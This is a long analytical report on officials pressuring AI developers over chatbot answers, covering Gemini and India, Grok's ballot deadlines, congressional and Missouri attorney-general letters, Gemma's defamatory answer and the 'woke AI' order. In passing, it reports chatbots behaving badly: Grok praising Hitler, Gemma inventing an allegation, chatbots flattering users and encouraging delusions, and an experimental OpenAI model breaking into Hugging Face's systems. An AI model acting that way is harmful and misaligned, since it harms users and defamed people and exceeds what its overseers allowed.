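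Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology and a member of Modi's party, replied to the screenshots on X, calling them "direct violations" of a rule under India's Information Technology Act and violations of several provisions of the criminal code. The rule requires online platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep listed kinds of unlawful content off their services. Chandrasekhar tagged Google and his own ministry, and Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) described this as a sign of further action. afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses* cited an Indian Express report that the government was soon preparing a formal notice to the company.

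Indian courts do not apply the American test for coercion, but Chandrasekhar's intervention differed sharply from the senators'. He helped run the ministry responsible for the rules, and within hours of a complaint involving his own party leader, he named the provisions he thought Google had broken.

Google told an Indian newspaper that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and political topics. The statement is good evidence that Google did something, but the company didn't disclose what. It is also unclear whom Google was responding to. Mukherji describes a barrage of criticism from Modi's supporters at the same time, and an academic was calling for "heavy intervention" by the government.

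Ray was mainly complaining about a double standard, and that part of his complaint was reasonable. Whether Modi's policies are fascist is a matter of judgment, but a researcher can test whether a chatbot treats three leaders alike by asking the same question about each of them many times. One screenshot per leader is a poor test because a chatbot's wording varies between attempts. Google could have removed the inconsistency by reporting the criticism of all three men or by declining to discuss any of them. The minister's post gave Google a reason to decline, since he objected to the answer about Modi and not to the vague ones about the other two.

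A week later, on March 1, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. With a general election weeks away, the ministry also warned them not to let their systems "threaten the integrity of the electoral process". Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to the row over Gemini, and notes that platforms had to report to the ministry on what they had done.

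The permission requirement would have put indirect pressure on chatbots' answers about Modi, because a developer waiting for approval has reason to avoid annoying the people who grant it. After objections from the technology industry, the ministry dropped the requirement on March 15, two weeks after introducing it, but kept the labels. By then Google had already "addressed" Gemini's answer, and no court publicly tested Chandrasekhar's accusation that the answer was illegal.

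### Grok and the ballot deadlines

The clearest early case of a request followed by a visible change came from American election officials. President Biden left the presidential race on July 21, 2024. Within hours Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, told users that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states" and listed nine of them, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. This was false, because all nine states still had time to change their candidates. The claim implied that Kamala Harris could not replace Biden on those ballots.

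Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer to verify the information. But people copied its answer into posts that reached millions, according to a letter to Musk from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024).

The officials first contacted X privately, through their national association. X replied that it would not correct the answer any time soon, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *X's AI chatbot 'Grok' spread misinformation about Minnesota's ballots* (2024) reported on July 25. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, called that reply the equivalent of a "shoulder shrug". Grok kept repeating the error until July 31.

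The public letter went out on August 5, after X had fixed the false answer. Simon signed it with his counterparts in Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, a group that CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* described as bipartisan. For a more lasting fix, they asked that Grok send anyone with a question about US elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries' association. ChatGPT already did this under a partnership with the association. The officials wrote urgently, using "immediately" twice, but they cited no law and mentioned no penalty. Their main argument was a quotation from Musk, who had written in 2022 that his platform needed to become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world".

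On August 21, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told Simon's office that Grok would direct users with election questions to Vote.gov, a federal site. Simon's office announced the change in *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024) and said it followed the officials' request. ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* confirmed that a line recommending Vote.gov now appeared before Grok's answers to election questions.

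The episode is unusually good evidence that officials influenced a chatbot. They publicly requested a specific change, and X made nearly the same change 16 days later and told them about it. But X never published its reasons, and it was also facing bad press. It chose a different website from the one in the letter, which suggests that it was using its own judgment, as companies are legally supposed to be free to do when officials persuade rather than coerce.

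The change was also shallow, because X only added a line above the answer linking to an official site. This required no retraining and would not have corrected a false deadline in the answer itself. It may still be the most useful fix for voters, since election rules change and an official site stays current while a model's training data goes out of date.

A request like this is much easier to defend than Chandrasekhar's. State law sets the ballot deadline, and the officials who signed the letter administer that law. Anyone, Republican or Democrat, can look up the date and check whether Grok gets it right. The question about Modi has no official answer, and a minister from Modi's party would be a poor choice to supply one. Chandrasekhar called Google's answer illegal, when he could have asked the company to cite its sources or to treat other leaders the same way.

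The secretaries' letter was harmless because its facts were already settled and public, and because X could refuse without losing anything the signers controlled. Calling a demand a factual correction isn't enough to make it harmless. The origin of the COVID virus was also a factual question, but nobody could look up the answer when Facebook removed posts about a laboratory leak under pressure from officials.

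### The House inquiry of March 2025

In March 2024 Jordan demanded information on the Biden administration's role in Gemini, the "woke" Google product. A year later he widened the inquiry to 16 companies. His letters of March 13, 2025 went to Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, but not to Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Jordan wanted the companies' communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request went back five years and covered efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

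These demands were letters, although some press reports called them subpoenas, including Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, a list of its correspondence, records requests for information to all 16 companies on that date. It separately labels as subpoenas a February 26 set of demands about foreign censorship and a March 6 demand to Alphabet about the Biden administration. A company that ignores a letter risks receiving a subpoena, and it can be held in contempt of Congress if it ignores that too.

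Jordan did not complain about any particular answer, so there is none to check for changes. He had a legitimate reason to ask, because Congress was well placed to find out whether White House staff had privately pressed AI developers as they had pressed Facebook. The committee's subpoenas had produced much of the best evidence that Justice Alito cited in Murthy. The inquiry itself could also have put pressure on companies. A company that had tried to reduce racial bias in its models now learned that a powerful chairman regarded such work as possible censorship, and that its old emails about it might become public.

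The committee has not announced any finding about a chatbot's answers from the 16 letters. In *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), it reported that technology companies had handed over thousands of internal documents, but those came from the subpoenas about foreign governments.

Alphabet made the best-known admission in September 2025, when its lawyers told the committee that the Biden administration had "pressed the Company" about certain user posts. The admission concerned YouTube videos rather than Gemini, and MLex's *Google felt pressure to remove content under Biden* (2025) describes it as a response to a subpoena. Google also promised to reinstate people it had banned for political speech. The Washington Examiner's *Google extends olive branch to conservatives as it seeks federal contracts* (2025) notes that the company was seeking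 government contracts at the time.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to YouTube's chief executive that Alphabet's statement "reads like a coerced confession" and was inconsistent with the testimony of 20 of its employees, who would have faced criminal penalties if they had lied to Congress (Raskin, 2025). Raskin had a partisan interest in clearing the Biden administration, just as Jordan had one in accusing it. But the employees' testimony deserves more weight than a lawyers' letter from a company that wanted something from the government, at least until the emails are public.

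## State attorneys general and political rankings, from July 2025

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to four companies about a chatbot ranking of presidents and suggested that it might amount to consumer fraud. Jim Jordan's letters of March 2025 had not complained about any particular chatbot answer.

### The test and the letters

The ranking came from MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press. On June 23, 2025, its researchers asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism alone. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, while Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank anyone.

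The researchers found some weak reasoning in the answers. Meta AI ranked Joe Biden first even though, according to its answer, its search results had no direct information on his stance. It also marked Trump down for threatening Harvard's tax-exempt status, although he made that threat over alleged antisemitism. But the group's own case against Biden was weak too. It cited a rise in antisemitic incidents from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024, but those figures don't measure what the president did about antisemitism.

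The test was a weak measurement. The researchers described using one prompt on one day and did not mention any repeat runs. Four of the chatbots could search the web, but the researchers used DeepSeek without search. The prompt did not specify whether "antisemitism" meant a president's policies, his words or the company he kept. A Missouri blogger called the prompts "misplaced and poorly designed" in a critique titled *How NOT to test AI models*.

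Bailey sent his letters on July 9. MRC Free Speech America (2025) later said two of its reports had prompted them, this one and another on Gemini's answers about the United States around Independence Day. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey asked whether the company had ever designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice. He also requested every document about suppressing or demoting any input "to produce a deliberately curated response", and every document explaining the ranking of Trump. Adi Robertson of The Verge, quoted in Platformer, observed that the request about inputs could cover virtually all of a company's records on training a model.

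Bailey also told Microsoft that Copilot was one of the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, and he asked for the records behind that ranking. According to the test he cited, Copilot had refused to answer, so it apparently never produced a ranking. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, included Copilot among the chatbots that gave "deeply misleading answers", but named only the other three as having ranked Trump last.

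The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reported a deadline of July 23, but Bailey's letter to Microsoft does not contain that date. Bailey asked the company to answer at its "earliest convenience" and to call if answering would take more than 30 days.

He did not write to xAI or DeepSeek, whose chatbots had ranked Trump first. Above the Law, a legal news site, found the omission of xAI curious, because less than 48 hours earlier xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been calling itself "MechaHitler" and recommending Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with Jewish people.

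OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond, and no reply to Bailey from any of the four companies has become public. Bailey left office in September 2025 for a senior post at the FBI. His successor, Catherine Hanaway, has announced no finding, settlement or lawsuit in the matter.

### How a consumer-protection investigation works

Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's consumer-protection law. It forbids deception, misrepresentation and the concealment of important facts in connection with the sale or advertisement of goods and services. Other states have similar laws. An attorney general can start looking into a company because of a news story or an advocacy group's test, even if no customer has complained.

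The first step is often a letter that a company can legally ignore. *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, a law firm's commentary (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025), describes Missouri's four questions as requests for voluntary responses. The next step is a civil investigative demand or subpoena, which the company must answer. It can follow soon after the letter. In August 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, Alabama joined other states in a letter demanding transparency from OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it had issued its own subpoena by August 24.

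Google and Meta had a particular reason to take Bailey's "voluntary" request seriously, because he had announced a civil investigative demand to both companies on June 27, twelve days before he wrote to them about Trump. That demand concerned the alleged suppression of content about firearms (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta*, 2025).

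A company that receives a compulsory demand can hand over the documents, negotiate a narrower request, or ask a state court to limit the demand or set it aside. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a judge to order compliance, and the court can punish the company for contempt if it defies the order. The attorney general needs grounds for suspicion to issue the demand, but doesn't need proof unless the state sues. In a Missouri lawsuit, the state can seek a court order against the practice, refunds for consumers and a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The penalty would be trivial for Microsoft unless a court counted each user, or each answer, as a separate violation.

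Many investigations end in a settlement, which can require changes to a company's technology as well as a payment. In the week of Bailey's letters, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student-loan company accused of using lending algorithms that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million. Singer and colleagues report that it also had to set up an oversight team, test its models for fair lending, keep a yearly inventory of them and stop using one of the measures that Massachusetts had objected to. A settlement with a chatbot maker could in principle require political-neutrality tests. The cases differ, though, because refusing a loan is a commercial decision with a measurable effect, while ranking presidents is commentary.

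An investigation costs a company money from early on, because lawyers have to find the relevant records, review them and argue about which ones the state may see, and staff have to stop deleting messages. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Missouri's, told OpenAI to preserve its records on the Hugging Face break-in and warned that failing to do so could bring court sanctions, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of letters like Bailey's, since an official can publish embarrassing internal messages and use them to demand changes. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, likewise thinks the purpose was to burden the companies.

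### Can a ranking deceive a consumer?

Deception law concerns what a company tells people about its product. If a company advertised an impartial assistant but used a hidden system prompt to make it put Trump last in every ranking, the company would have lied about its product, whatever anyone thinks of Trump. Bailey's theory is plausible in that form. To prove it, he would need an advertised claim, evidence that the claim was false, and some reason to think it mattered to customers.

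Bailey's office said the chatbots were "advertising themselves to be neutral", but he quoted no advertisement, and his letter to Microsoft cites no slogan, web page or terms of service. The letter's description of chatbots that "simply ferret out facts from the vast worldwide web" is Bailey's own wording. A company that publishes neutrality scores, as Anthropic did later that year, gives an attorney general a much more definite claim to check. This creates an awkward incentive, because companies may be safest if they avoid making promises or publishing scores.

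It is hard to call the ranking itself false. Bailey pointed to Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked ChatGPT the question, it cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of "shylock" as an insult for bankers, and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. Both lists are accurate, but which one counts for more is a matter of opinion, and Brown argues that no judge would find an objective answer. Bailey's complaint about the dates of America's founding was stronger, since a date can be wrong, but his press release gave no example.

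Chatbots make unintended mistakes, so even a false answer would not prove that the company had deceived anyone about its product. Bailey's evidence consisted only of outputs. Google had deliberately tuned Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 and explained this only after they went wrong, so Brown is too quick to call it laughable that large companies would deliberately train their products to be biased against Trump. Still, a political lean that rival companies' chatbots share is more likely to come from similar training text and methods than from an order inside any one company. In August 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a study in which five chatbots rated 26 think tanks. MRC Free Speech America reported that all five, including Musk's Grok, favored the left, and that center-left institutions averaged 3.4 out of 5 for objectivity, compared with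 1.8 for right-leaning ones.

Above the Law makes a different objection, that the answers are the product, so nobody lied to induce a purchase. This is partly right, since a free user who reads a ranking has bought nothing. But Missouri's law also covers advertising, and people pay monthly for chatbots they trust. The bigger problem for Bailey's claim is that he identified no Missourian who subscribed because of a promise of neutrality. The only users in his account were researchers looking for bias.

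A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a more careful version of the theory. In a draft policy statement released for comment on July 1, the FTC (2026) warned that companies may deceive consumers if they distort a chatbot's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. According to the advertising-law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the commission cites companies' own marketing as evidence that they promise the best answer they can give. It exempts ordinary errors and targets deliberate decisions to put another goal ahead of accuracy. A company could still pursue such a goal if it told users clearly and prominently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The statement is not a rule and creates no new legal duty.

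The commission's main example is a developer secretly training a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes a further warning that changing answers to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI act, could deceive consumers. Trump had ordered the commission in December 2025 to address such state laws, and its two members, both Republicans, voted for the proposal. Google declined to comment on it, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

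Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), urged the commission to withdraw the statement. They argued that a chatbot has no natural, undistorted answer for a developer to depart from, because a usable assistant requires post-training, and post-training always involves choosing which answers are better. They compared the proposal to a rule that a newspaper must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer if an agency thinks the paper puts ideology before accuracy. They added that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

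Their argument about choices is strong for rankings and other judgments, where the commission would have to decide which answer a model should have given. It is weaker for plain facts. If a company secretly trained its chatbot to give a false unemployment figure, the figure would be wrong however much judgment had gone into the rest of the model. The practical problem is that a developer who cannot tell which choices the commission would call ideological may adjust the model until nobody there objects.

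### A request or a threat?

Bailey never told any company to change an answer. He presented the letters as a continuation of Missouri's lawsuit against the Biden administration. He argued that officials and platforms had used supposedly independent fact-checkers to suppress dissent, and that chatbots were now "Factcheck 2.0". In his view, he was defending the public against hidden censorship, and the companies' records would show whether it existed.

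Lakier, the critic of jawboning, told Platformer that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how products rank Trump. Douek called the fraud theory "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake". FIRE contrasts that theory with proper uses of consumer law, such as investigating faulty toasters or false advertising.

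The Supreme Court's factors from Vullo give a less one-sided picture than either camp does. The wording of the Microsoft letter is mixed. Bailey wrote "I am asking for your voluntary compliance", but in the same sentence he called the results "openly biased" to any reasonable observer, and his office told the public that he had sent a "formal demand letter". He had direct authority and emphasized it, writing that the companies' activities "fall squarely within my authority". In that respect he was much closer to New York's insurance regulator than to the election officials who wrote to Musk about ballot deadlines.

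He also mentioned two consequences, a breach of Missouri law and the possibility that biased answers might take Microsoft out of the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers". As Brown explains, Section 230's protection does not depend on neutrality, and it may not cover text that a chatbot writes at all. Bailey couldn't revoke the immunity, but a company could worry that he would argue the point in court or that friendly members of Congress would take it up.

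There is no public evidence on whether the companies felt threatened: no executive has testified, as the Rhode Island book distributor did, and no internal email has come out. Bailey's best defense is that he asked for documents and never said a company could satisfy him by ranking Trump higher. But he objected to a particular opinion about the president, chose his targets partly by their chatbots' answers, and called those answers a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". A judge could reasonably read this as a threat meant to suppress speech. The case is weaker than the NRA's, though, because the NRA alleged that a regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer if it cut ties with the NRA.

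### Fighting a demand

A company that considers an investigation retaliatory can resist it in state court or sue the attorney general in federal court. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, chose to sue. After it reported in November 2023 that X had displayed advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened a consumer-protection investigation and demanded Media Matters' records. Bailey also opened an investigation. In a statement on the Missouri Attorney General's Office website, he argued that Media Matters claimed to correct misinformation but had created it, and so might have raised money from donors "under false pretenses". He applies the same reasoning to chatbots. If an organization says it deals in truth but publishes what the attorney general considers untrue, its customers or donors may be victims of fraud.

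Media Matters argued that the investigations punished it for its journalism. A federal trial judge in Washington blocked Paxton's demand in April 2024 and Bailey's that August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order against Paxton in May 2025 (*Media Matters v. Paxton*). The judges rejected Paxton's argument that his demand could do no harm until a court enforced it. They reasoned that retaliation can injure a speaker before any enforcement, and Media Matters had shown that its staff were holding back on reporting. They also relied on Paxton's public attacks on the group as evidence of his motive. Bailey's press release about the chatbots could be similar evidence against him in a suit by OpenAI or Google.

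Such a claim can still fail if the target sues too early. First Choice Women's Resource Centers runs centers in New Jersey that counsel pregnant women against abortion. In 2023 the state's Democratic attorney general, who suspected it of misleading clients and donors, subpoenaed its records, including donors' names. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the subpoena would frighten donors away. The trial judge and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, thought it had sued too early because no state court had yet forced it to comply. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in June 2025, three weeks before Bailey sent his letters. When the companies received them, the Third Circuit's decision therefore still conflicted with another appeals court's ruling that a target could sue at once.

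A voluntary letter is harder to challenge in court than either of these, because the recipient can decline to answer. The companies also had more to lose than Media Matters did, since they sell to governments, need permits for data centers and lobby against state AI laws. Douek argues that the formal legal rule makes little difference when companies find it politically safer to appease officials than to fight them. The silence of all four companies is consistent with that explanation, but their lawyers may instead have decided that a weak letter deserved no reply.

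### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a stronger factual basis for her complaint. In October 2025 she wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, the company's family of small open models for software developers. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a false allegation involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign. No one had made such an accusation, and the year of the campaign was also wrong. Blackburn called the answer defamation rather than a "hallucination". She had already raised false answers about conservatives with a Google executive at a Senate hearing on jawboning. In her letter, she told the company to shut the model down until it could control it.

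Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, the website where people could chat with it directly. The company said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, so the change limited who was likely to see a false answer but did not make the model more accurate.

This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the Missouri case, since Google acted almost immediately and on the same product. It is also a much better use of an official's voice, because the invented crime was false regardless of anyone's politics, and Blackburn could have sued over it like any other citizen. Her letter's further claim of a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives is more contestable. A model that makes up facts about one senator may make them up about many people, and one false answer cannot show whether it does so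 more often about members of one party.

### Harm to children and delusional conversations

Most attorneys general who have challenged chatbot companies have focused on safety rather than politics, often working across party lines. On August 25, 2025, 44 of them wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI, xAI and other companies about the dangers of chatbots to children. Two Republicans, from Tennessee and South Carolina, and two Democrats, from Illinois and North Carolina, led the group (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). In a footnote to the letter, the signers mentioned reports that Meta's internal rules let chatbots produce "verifiably false" content, but they put that issue outside the letter's scope (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

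That December, 42 attorneys general signed a letter about sycophantic and delusional conversations, in which a chatbot flatters a user or encourages false beliefs. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, which published the letter, says Missouri's attorney general was among them. The letter cites reports of teenagers' suicides and of a murder-suicide in Connecticut in which ChatGPT may have played a part. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* links the letter to a subpoena that OpenAI received in June 2026. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a list of the subpoena's subjects, including advertising, health data, minors, company policies and "model sycophancy". The ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that New York and Colorado were among the states leading the investigation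 and that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

Lawsuits followed, unlike in Missouri's dispute over the presidents. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding the risks. By mid-October, eight more states had sued or announced suits (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). He had already served a subpoena about incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

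These cases rest on the same kind of law that Bailey cited, but they fit that law better. The states are challenging what OpenAI told the public about the safety of its own product, and they point to people who were harmed. Courts can examine the statements and the harm without deciding which president has the better record.

The safety cases still put pressure on what chatbots say. Making a chatbot less likely to agree with a teenager's delusions may also make it less likely to agree with an adult's political opinions, because developers often train both habits together. If a settlement requires OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, its political conversations could change for all users, even though no attorney general had complained about them.

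## The federal order on "woke AI" and its guidance, July to December 2025

Two weeks after Andrew Bailey wrote to four companies about the ranking of presidents, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), limits which language models federal agencies may buy. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two White House advisers on AI, designed it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks publicly thanked the conservative strategist Chris Rufo for helping to define "woke".

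Trump's order covered only models that the government buys. He wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work, but that as a buyer it had an obligation to refuse models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

### What the order requires

The order opens with an attack on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump called an "existential threat to reliable AI". His definition of DEI in AI covers distorting facts about race or sex, which any buyer would object to, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars use and debate.

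Trump gave three examples without naming a product. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which clearly refers to images Gemini produced in 2024. Another would not generate images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third generated a response saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples involve images, but the order's binding rules apply to language models.

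Those rules are the two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

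The exception allows a model to write an argument against affirmative action for a speechwriter who asks for one, because the user prompted it. A developer could also keep a deliberate slant if it made that slant plain to users. The word "intentionally" seems to exempt a slant that a model picked up from its training data, although the requirement that models be neutral has no such limit.

Trump also told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid requiring model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where practicable. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" as long as the developer discloses it, and called this "pretty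 light touch", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*. Chilson is largely right about the neutrality principle, but the allowance doesn't extend to truth-seeking, so a developer can't excuse a false answer by publishing the instruction that caused it.

Under the order, every new contract must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor breaks the contract, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time and loses the work, it must pay the agency's decommissioning costs. The order does not define or cap those costs. For an agency that uses a model in its daily work, they could include removing it from several systems. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. At those prices,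 a vendor could easily owe more for the removal of its model than it had earned from the sale.

### The budget office's memo

Russell Vought, the budget director, issued the guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, three weeks after Trump's deadline. It is much drier than the order and never mentions DEI. Vought restated both principles almost word for word, but he cut "such as DEI" from the ideological neutrality principle, which forbids manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas".

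The omission makes the guidance look more even-handed, because an agency that copied Vought's wording into a contract would forbid a conservative slant as clearly as a progressive one. But Trump's order remained in force with its original wording, so vendors could still see which dogma the White House had in mind.

The memo covers any language model an agency buys, for any use, including models inside other software and models sold through resellers. Vought exempted national-security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. He also exempted free open-source models and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work. Agencies need to follow the guidance for image generators only "where practicable". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) finds this flexibility notable,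 given the order's complaints about pictures.

An agency must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback on answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

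Many developers already publish the first three, and none of those has to cover politics. If an agency decides that its planned use calls for more, it can also ask for more revealing material, namely the system prompts that govern answers on uncertain or disputed matters, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test uses paired prompts on political topics, in which the tester makes the same request from opposite sides and compares the answers.

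An agency can also ask about any changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". That covers the European Union and China, but also states such as California and Colorado. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, Sacks accused Democratic states of looking for ways to make developers add a "DEI layer" to their models, and said this raised "very serious First Amendment concerns". Such state laws and the federal purchase condition are both attempts by officials to influence how developers train models on the same subject, though Sacks could fairly argue that a state law binds every developer in a market, while a purchase condition binds only companies that want the sale.

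Agencies had to include the new terms in any request for bids issued after December 11. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their buying policies and create a way for staff to report AI answers that violate the principles. They were to amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and no later than before using an option to extend them. Hickok calls this a "massive loophole" because most of the leading developers already had contracts. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director renews it.

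Vought also told agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This helps an agency end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring warns of further risks, including a ban from federal contracting and liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that deceive the government to get paid. A vendor could face these penalties for knowingly submitting a misleading bias test.

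### Buying a chatbot for a park website

Suppose the National Park Service wants a chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions about battlefields. A small software company offers one it built on a large developer's model.

The Park Service must include terms on the two principles in its request for bids and ask for the four basic items. The software company forwards the developer's use policy and model card, and adds its own user guide and a feedback address. None of these items shows how the chatbot discusses Confederate monuments.

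Vought suggested that public-facing models may need closer scrutiny, so the Park Service also asks for the instructions that the developer and the software company each gave the model, and for the results of paired tests. One pair might be "Write a short case for removing this Confederate statue" and "Write a short case for keeping it". A reviewer would check whether the chatbot writes both, and whether it argues one well but fills the other with warnings.

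Suppose the Park Service signs a contract for a chatbot, and an employee reports it for telling a visitor that slavery was the main cause of the Civil War. The Park Service should reject this complaint because the order's truth-seeking principle prioritizes historical accuracy.

A second complaint is harder to settle because the order and the memo leave open whether disclosure to the agency is enough. A visitor asked when a statue went up, and the chatbot gave the date and added that many people find the statue hurtful. The software company traces the remark to a line in its system prompt telling the model to "acknowledge the harm that monuments can cause". It replies that it gave the Park Service this prompt before the sale, and Trump did allow vendors to comply through disclosure. But the neutrality principle requires that the judgment be readily accessible to the end user, and the visitor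 never saw the prompt.

The software company would probably delete the line, because that takes minutes, while if it refused it could lose the contract and have to pay for taking the chatbot down. The Park Service would not have to prove that the line was ideological, and people outside the two organizations might never learn that the chatbot had changed.

### What a buyer may demand

The First Amendment restricts the government much less as a buyer than as a regulator. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on the condition that the funded projects not counsel abortion. In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the order's principles are similar because they work as product specifications and apply to the models the government buys rather than to everything the vendor does. Rozenshtein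 is scathing about the order's opening section but considers the order likely constitutional.

The main limit on such conditions comes from a dispute over AIDS funding, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), or AOSI. Congress had offered money to private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but they could not use it to promote prostitution and had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected to the required policy because staying publicly neutral helped their work in some countries, as the Supreme Court recounted when the dispute returned in 2020 (*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*, Justia).

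Six justices struck down the pledge. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*. The ban on spending the money to promote prostitution stayed within the program, but the pledge reached beyond it, because a group could hardly oppose prostitution in its funded work and then take the opposite position on its own "time and dime", as Russell (2013), in *Details*, quotes the decision. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas in dissent, saw the pledge as a way to choose suitable partners and pointed out that any group could decline the money.

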